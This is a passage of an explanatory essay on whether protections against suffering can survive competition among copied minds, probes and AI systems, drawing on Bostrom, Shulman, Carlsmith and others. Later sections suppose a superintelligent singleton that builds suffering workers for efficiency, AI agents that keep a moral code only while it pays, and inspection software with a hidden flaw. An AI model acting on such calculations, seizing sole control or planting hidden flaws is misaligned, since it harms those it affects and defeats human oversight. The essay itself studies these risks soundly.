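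Error correction can make copying errors extremely rare. Suppose a stored digit, either 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during copying. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the digit comes out wrong only if at least two copies change, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With seven copies, the chance is about 3.5 in $10^{23}$.

This protects agents against accidents but not against deliberate changes with unexpected effects. Bostrom lists several ways new traits could appear even if every copy were perfect. Agents could combine mental modules in new ways, enhance their abilities, grow up, learn, or pick up ideas from one another. A module that measures how far results fall short of a goal and one that makes a signal feel urgent might each be harmless alone but together produce something like dread. A library of 1,000 modules contains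 about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, far more than anyone would want to test for suffering.

Pearce describes a similar case in animals, the "Doogie mice", which scientists gave an extra copy of a gene involved in learning. The mice had better memories but were also chronically more sensitive to pain. He imagines ambitious parents giving their children several copies before anyone had tested the effects, and producing gifted children in constant pain. The pain would be a side effect of getting the memory the parents wanted, not the result of a copying error. Preference training also had an unintended effect on OLMo's choices.

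Bostrom calls it a "non-starter" to rely only on preventing unwanted types from arising. This might require a society that banned personal experiments, enhancement and social change. It would also come too late, because some people already have the dispositions he expects competition to favour. It is too late to prevent the capacity to suffer as well, since everyone now has it. If 1% of the population still lacked hedonic floors when everyone else had them, and had a 1% advantage per generation, they would make up half the population in about 460 generations.

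Still, prevention could make the floor last much longer. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent lets others it trusts reverse any change it would not have approved of beforehand. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself, made before the change, as the judge. This would work well if the change made the emulation openly miserable, but less well if the change made it hide its misery or sincerely believe that the misery was worthwhile.

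A designer could also build in several safeguards, as Pearce has proposed. Suppose an agent has three independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent suffering, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in each generation. The chance that all three fail in the same generation is one in a trillion. But if nobody repairs them, after 10,000 generations (about 27 years with daily copying) each has a 63% chance of having failed, and there is a 25% chance that all three have. Backup safeguards therefore need regular inspection, because an agent feels the same with one working safeguard as with three.

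Inspections may also have to keep improving. If a lineage has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its floor in each generation, it is more likely than not to have lost it after 700,000 generations. If better technology halves the chance every generation, the total chance of loss never exceeds two in a million. Bostrom proposes that a civilisation sending out colonists should improve its checks in this way, so that the chance of defection approaches zero.

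### Could the cost be as small as a trillionth?

Carl Shulman (2012) gives the most optimistic estimate of how much competitiveness an agent would lose by being kind. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, he imagines two civilisations that begin colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

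The Eudaimonians would do this by first sending out self-copying probes as fast as the Locusts did, and creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could. Until then, they would only have to carry an instruction to do so. A probe would already need vast stores of information about navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might add a billionth to its data. Since data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Shulman says random events such as meteorite impacts would matter more.

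The argument also depends on the race ending, because any disadvantage would eventually be decisive in a race that went on forever. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race would end.

Shulman also considers the worry that colonists would waste whole solar systems to gain tiny amounts of speed. He accepts that the Eudaimonians would at first have to waste as much as the Locusts. But extra speed would win less and less territory as the universe filled up, so the Eudaimonians could stop and keep the remaining resources for happy lives.

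A simplified calculation shows how much his conclusion depends on the cost being tiny. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, each star goes to whoever arrives first, and probes can fly straight past occupied stars. If the Eudaimonians travel at a fraction $k$ of the Locusts' speed, they get a sphere with a radius of

$$\frac{10k}{1-k^2}\ \text{light years}.$$

If they are slower by one part in a trillion, the radius of their sphere is 5 trillion light years, far beyond anything they could reach, so the two civilisations split the accessible universe about evenly. If they are 1% slower, the radius is only about 500 light years, a very small part of our galaxy. To get a sphere 10 billion light years in radius, they could be slower by at most about one part in two billion.

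A hedonic floor also differs from the Eudaimonians' instruction because it has to protect agents while they are competing, whereas the Eudaimonians can put off creating happy lives until the competition is over. Shulman's estimate of a trillionth of an agent's fitness is for storing an instruction, and we can infer very little from it about how much fitness a worker would lose by being motivated without pain. If a floor did reduce fitness by only a trillionth, competition would hardly matter. With daily copying, a variant without the floor would need about 38 billion years to grow from one in a million to half the population.

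A commenter on the post said that the plan required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. But the instruction does nothing during the race, so selection wouldn't preserve it, just as it wouldn't preserve a neutral floor. If probes copied themselves once every 10 light years, a line of them would go through a billion generations in 10 billion light years. With a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the instruction in each generation, 63% of lines would lose it.

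Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. With seven copies of an instruction a million digits long, the chance of a wrong digit over the whole journey would be about 3.5 in 100 million. Copying errors therefore aren't a serious problem for his argument, but probes that learned or redesigned themselves along the way would be harder to control.

Another objection in the comments is that the probes might suffer. If running out of energy felt to each probe like starving to death, the race could contain a great deal of misery. Shulman replies that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, and would have little room for computation. Even if their control systems felt as bad as possible, he expects the happy lives created later to outweigh their suffering, because those lives would use so many more resources. That may be right if happiness and suffering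 can be added up. But it leaves open the possibility that the floor fails during the race, and people who think happiness can't make up for agony would reject it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* is much gloomier. It gives about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces, partly because people might put profit and power before compassion and widely use programs that suffer. This estimate deliberately leaves out happiness, so it could be correct even if the Eudaimonians did as well as Shulman expects.

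Happy colonists might also start competing with one another. The same critic in the comments warned that a settled world could undergo its own Darwinian evolution and end up with more misery than happiness, and worried that defending settled stars could use up all their resources. Shulman replied that stars are far apart, and that threatened colonists could at least use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years. This would let the colonists enjoy the resources before an attacker arrived, but it wouldn't prevent new types from evolving among them.

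Postponing kindness until competition ends is even harder on Earth. Shulman's race ends because galaxies move out of reach, but nothing similar would end competition between employers of emulations. An employer that planned to give its workers hedonic floors once it had no rivals might never get the chance.

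## Whether competition could be stopped or steered

Employers could more easily guarantee hedonic floors for their workers if no rival could undercut them. Bostrom thinks that if competition does favour the wrong kinds of agent, only a singleton could prevent this in the long run. His argument is about protecting eudaemonic agents, and he doesn't apply it to suffering. Most of it applies to suffering too, although some of his remedies are less suited to suffering than to the loss of consciousness and play.

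### Why one country is not enough

A government can change which agents multiply fastest inside its borders. Bostrom objects that selection would then operate between governments. A country that favours eudaemonic agents would produce less than it could, unless favouring them is the most productive policy. Countries that maximise only output would grow faster, and the first country would become marginal, die out or abandon its policy.

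In an economy of emulations, a country that protects its agents from suffering might soon fall behind. Hanson supposes that output doubles about every 30 days. If a law requiring hedonic floors slowed one country's doubling time to 30.3 days, a rival that started level would have an economy 2.3 times as large after ten years and 65 times as large after fifty. Bostrom points out that leaders who foresaw this might abandon their policies early, so suffering could return because they expected to be outcompeted.

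The calculation assumes that floors slow growth. If a country paid for them by cutting back on luxuries, it could invest as much as before, and its rival's advantage would not compound. A country with plenty of luxuries could do this for a long time, but one that already had to invest everything to keep pace could not.

A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can be less productive without being outcompeted. Bostrom uses the term broadly, to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. It could interfere little in most people's lives and allow experiments, provided it could step in later if one turned out badly. He thinks surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to form, and that a series of disasters might persuade people they need one.

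### Taxing or banning suffering

Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing mental functions crude, because he assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most valuable. A singleton could also restrict what non-eudaemonic agents own and ban the most dangerous types.

A tax would work less well against suffering. Suppose dread adds 3 credits a day to most workers' output but 30 credits to a reactor inspector's. If employers were taxed 10 credits a day for each worker who felt dread, most jobs would be free of it, but the inspectors' employers would pay the tax and still come out 20 credits ahead. That is a good result for Bostrom's purposes, since he only needs eudaemonic agents to flourish somewhere. But the inspectors would still suffer, so abolishing suffering would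 require a ban, or a tax high enough that no employer could profit from suffering.

Suffering is the easier problem in another respect, because someone who only wants to prevent it can allow unfeeling workers as well as happy ones. Bostrom thinks many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful, and that robots without feelings could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources overall. If an unfeeling machine could inspect reactors as well as a frightened emulation, a ban on dread would cost the employer nothing. A ban or a tax would still require a way to tell which minds suffer, and a tax on visible distress would mostly encourage employers to hide it.

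People who value happy minds could also just pay for them, without any government. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- Property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could rob the others, or get laws passed in their own favour, and nobody yet owns most of space.
- Values may drift, as hedonic floors can, if eudaemonic agents change their preferences or have offspring who don't share them.
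- People may leave the expense to others. Suppose a million people would each pay 10 credits to see suffering end, and ending it would cost 2 credits each. One person who pays 2 credits removes a millionth of the suffering, which is worth only a hundred-thousandth of a credit to that person. Nobody pays, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

Markets are also a weak protection against suffering, because the minds that suffer may own nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. An emulation on subsistence wages, for example, can't outbid an employer who wants it to be anxious.

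### Surviving by joining the winners

Bostrom allows that some eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. When two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out, but intelligent agents can form alliances. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently by letting others scan them and control their motivation. Before a war, rival coalitions would try to recruit uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the eventual winner. Those agents would be permanently safe because the winner could not break its promise.

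He calls this a "detour" because the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton anyway, and the world would have gone through a destructive and possibly fatal war to get it.

A negotiated alliance offers less hope of ending suffering. Happy agents would negotiate for their own safety, and some of their allies might want a guaranteed right to run frightened workers, who would have no part in the negotiations. If the alliance could never change its terms, it might then protect both its happy members and the employers of miserable workers forever.

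### Pearce's crowded planet

Pearce also expects central control of reproduction, mainly to prevent overpopulation once people no longer age. In the BLTC talk he calls this "a truly sinister prediction". He imagines compulsory long-acting contraception from an early age, and asks whether it could be fail-safe and how anyone would enforce it. He also warns that rulers who never grow old might be almost impossible to remove. The only alternative he sees is for the state to ration anti-ageing treatment, which he finds scarcely credible.

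Pearce hopes biotechnology could make the controls bearable. HedWeb's *Objections. No 31* suggests using drugs or gene editing to reduce people's craving for children when they can't have any, though Pearce asks who would decide when to switch such desires on and off. In the talk, he adds that state intrusion need not feel distressing, because something that served the same function as distress without the feeling might be enough.

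Removing citizens' wish for children might spare them a great deal of grief, but it would also make a government's power easier to abuse, because a government that could do this could probably remove their wish to resist too.

Pearce admits that controlling births doesn't guarantee happy minds, but says that in such a world it would take an implausible amount of premeditation to create someone who suffered. That is reasonable for parents who might otherwise have had children by accident, but less so for employers who test a thousand moods before choosing one, because they routinely plan that carefully.

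### Whether competition has to be harsh

Central control would matter less if agents never became poor enough for small costs to ruin them. Hanson predicted that subsistence incomes are likely in the long run. In reply, Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* listed six ways the world might avoid them. The list is about income, so the last column of the table adds what each scenario could mean for suffering.

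| Scenario | What keeps incomes above subsistence | Consequence for suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One power limits population everywhere | It could require hedonic floors too, if it wanted to |
| Strong security | Communities limit their own numbers and keep out invaders and migrants | Each community could permit or forbid suffering |
| Non-human capital | Countries that raise too many people and build too few machines lose power | Countries would still compete, perhaps with frightened workers |
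| Unlimited growth | Physics or the nature of value allows economic growth without end | Employers could afford floors as long as growth kept up with copying |
| Selfish memes | Ideas spread by diverting effort away from having children | An idea could spread whether or not it made people happy |
| Repeated disasters | War, disease or something stranger keeps numbers down | The disasters would cause suffering themselves |

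Hanson replied that his claims were mostly about median income. A few well-defended nations could limit their populations and grow rich while the typical person worldwide stayed poor. Dai answered that strong security could still keep the median high if something also led most nations to adopt population controls, and that this was much more likely than getting every nation to agree.

Another commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* argued, much as Bostrom does, that evolution would eventually overcome any obstacle to having children. Someone else compared society to a body. Most cells in a body could keep dividing, but signals stop healthy cells from doing so, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't respond. Similarly, a society might contain runaway breeding indefinitely if it added controls faster than mutations accumulated. However, the body's controls sometimes fail and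 people die of cancer, even though a body is something like a singleton for its cells.

Prosperity would let employers afford minimum standards for longer and give people time to agree on something better, but it wouldn't stop selection. Lewontin's example of bacteria shows that selection continues even when food is plentiful.

### What it would take to choose the future

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. This is good evidence that competition can spread a way of life that is worse for the people living it, although skeletons don't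 show how those people felt.

Many countries today keep practices that seem to hold them back. Assadi's example is restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But he thinks countries may be free to keep such practices only temporarily. If the wealth people can get from fixed resources is limited, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it down. Technology also changes so fast now that selection has little time to favour the institutions that suit each stage. If technology stopped advancing, selection would have enough time. So a hedonic floor that survived a century of rapid change might still fail in the long stable period afterwards.

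Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government ($G$), strong coordination between many powers ($C$), or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers ($D$). If competition is bound to shape the future without any of these, the probability of an evolutionary future $E$ is at least

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{neither } G \text{ nor } C).$$

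Someone who gives each factor a probability of 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5% likely, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. If each factor were about 22%, this lower bound would be 1%. Assadi doesn't defend particular numbers, but argues that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility. An evolutionary future need not be miserable, though. If a third of such futures favoured suffering, the 12.5% bound would imply a lower bound of about 4% for a future that favours suffering.

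It is hard to say how likely a world government is. Assadi notes that political units have grown larger over history, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. International bodies mostly rely on offering or withholding benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear technology. Conquest might become possible if one country's economy suddenly pulled ahead. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump by a country starting at 15% could give it nearly all of world output. But nuclear weapons let weak states resist strong ones, and economic growth might speed up in several countries at once.

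If defenders had the advantage, communities could ignore their competitors. The Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect colonies in space in the same way. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would have the advantage in space, because whoever reached a star first would need few resources to hold it against attackers from far away, but admitted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

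Even if defenders have the advantage, it would protect cruel communities as much as happy ones. Another commenter argued that if the rulers of a star system caused terrible suffering, nobody outside could fight a just war to stop them.

### Agreements without a ruler

Whether agreements could replace a ruler depends on why people compete in harmful ways. Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they could trust would benefit them all. Employers would be in the same position if they all preferred contented workers and used dread to motivate them only because their rivals did.

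People sometimes limit competition without a government. Assadi retells the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's case of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn in the best places. The fishers policed the system themselves, since they could see who was in whose spot. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An agreement to prevent suffering among workers would be harder to police, because an employer can't see how a rival's workers feel.

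Assadi hopes that better lie detectors could show whether negotiators mean what they say. Countries could also put money in escrow and lose it if they broke a treaty, or jointly build "treaty bots" to enforce the terms. He is cautious about these ideas and gives an example of how such a machine could be rigged. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software with a hidden flaw that expert readers would miss. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. An inspection program for hedonic floors could contain the same kind of hidden flaw.

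Carlsmith's other problem is harder, because agreement may not help at all. The "strategy-stealing assumption" is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can copy whatever their rivals do and use what they gain differently. Shulman's Eudaimonians do this when they race the Locusts across space. But the assumption fails if good agents object to the winning strategy itself. For example, someone who wants to abolish agony can't copy a rival that uses agony to motivate its workers. Carlsmith mentions strategies that involve suffering, and also agents that get ahead because they never stop to think about the suffering they cause.

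Carlsmith's worst case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants growth and consumption for their own sake. It has no interest in agreeing to slow down, because it likes competing. Most employers would be easier to deal with. An employer that frightens its workers because a frightened worker produces 103 credits a day instead of 100 would stop if someone paid it 4 credits a day per worker.

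However, paying people not to cause suffering could give them a reason to cause it. Sotala and Gloor raise the possibility that some civilisations would create suffering on purpose to extort those who want to reduce it. Agreements would therefore need penalties as well as payments.

Agents who share a moral code could impose the penalties without a government. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* describes a hypothetical code whose followers favor one another. Suppose an agent without a hedonic floor earns 3 credits more on each deal, but followers of the code charge it 5 credits extra. If a share $p$ of its trading partners follow the code, it loses an average of $5p$ credits per deal, so having no floor becomes a disadvantage once $p$ exceeds 60%. Below that share, the code needs some other support.

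Bostrom counts a universal code of this kind as a singleton, so his view is closer to decentralised agreement than it first appears. A code and a world government would both have to cover most of the economy and detect cheating, but no single ruler could turn the code against the people it protects. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination between many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

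It is unclear whether AI systems would keep to such a code. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) says we roughly understand a world with one dominant AI but have no real idea what a world with trillions of AIs would be like. A reader of the LessWrong version argued that a capable enough AI could work out when to cooperate without valuing friendship at all. Agents like that would follow the code for as long as doing so served their goals better than breaking it.

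### When the protector is the danger

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Its subjects would have no free country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it last, because a ruler would find it easier to "Avoid all change" than to work out which changes are dangerous. The lack of competitors that would protect a kind singleton would also protect one that ran on suffering.

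Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could either prevent suffering or cause it. They think it is the most likely way for a singleton to form soon, and say it could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, including suffering caused by competition. But even without competitors, it would have reasons to work efficiently. If pain were the most efficient way to direct its worker programs, it might build them to feel pain. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, and a superintelligence that ruled everything would not face that pressure.

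The machine might not prevent this even if it had good intentions. It might care only about minds like ours, or care about suffering but care more about something else. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a machine that wants as much happiness as possible and accepts an estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. At that rate, spending a year designing painless robots would lose about $3\times10^{21}$ potential lives, so the machine might decide to send robots that suffered.

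Such workers might have no pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that bad emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while good ones encourage play and help people build skills and friendships. A ruler that supplied its workers with everything they needed might find only the bad emotions useful. Those workers could be worse off than emulations in a competitive economy, who might at least be able to change employers.

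The choice between competition and a singleton depends on how likely each is to cause suffering, and how much. Suppose competition has a 20% chance of leading to vast suffering and a singleton has a 10% chance. If a bad singleton would cause five times as much suffering as bad competition, the singleton's expected suffering is two and a half times as great, even though it is less likely to go wrong. Nobody knows the real numbers, and if the outcome were permanent, better estimates would come too late to change it.

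Carlsmith compares the urge to prevent dangerous competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people who ask for more control tend to picture the version they would like best, which they may not get. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values.

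He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and perhaps any intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious. That may comfort someone who fears a universe without consciousness, but if competition favours pain, conscious locusts would be worse than unconscious ones.

### Where control would leak

A singleton would have to enforce its rules on a lot of hardware. In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)* (2025), Carlsmith cites an estimate that Nvidia's installed chips were equivalent to about 4 million of its H100 processors. By his own very rough estimate, one H100 has about the computing capacity of a human brain. If each could run a mind, inspectors who missed one chip in a thousand would overlook 4,000 minds.

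Selection could also continue inside the government. Carlsmith notes that selection operates at many levels, and asks whether a singleton would have to stop it at all of them. If ministries competed for budgets, for example, a ministry whose workers were driven by dread might get more done and receive more money the next year.

Distance makes enforcement harder still. A report from a colony 50,000 light years away takes 50,000 years to arrive, and a reply takes another 50,000. With daily copying, the colonists could go through 36.5 million generations before the reply arrived. Bostrom would therefore give colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. He adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it could reliably instil this desire. Until then, it would have to stop everyone else from leaving, because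 it could never catch a ship that had a head start and was travelling at close to the speed of light.

One objection on HedWeb is that if there are millions of other civilisations, the most advanced will decide what happens to the universe, and anything humans do about suffering will be local and temporary. Pearce doubts the premise because nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. He tentatively concludes that there are no spacefaring ones within a few billion light years.

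Carlsmith also guesses that life is very rare and that we may never meet another civilisation. But he accepts that a civilisation that had restrained competition at home would probably lose to one that had always maximised power, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with it. Even a singleton that had ruled a galaxy peacefully for a billion years would then control only its own region and face a rival.
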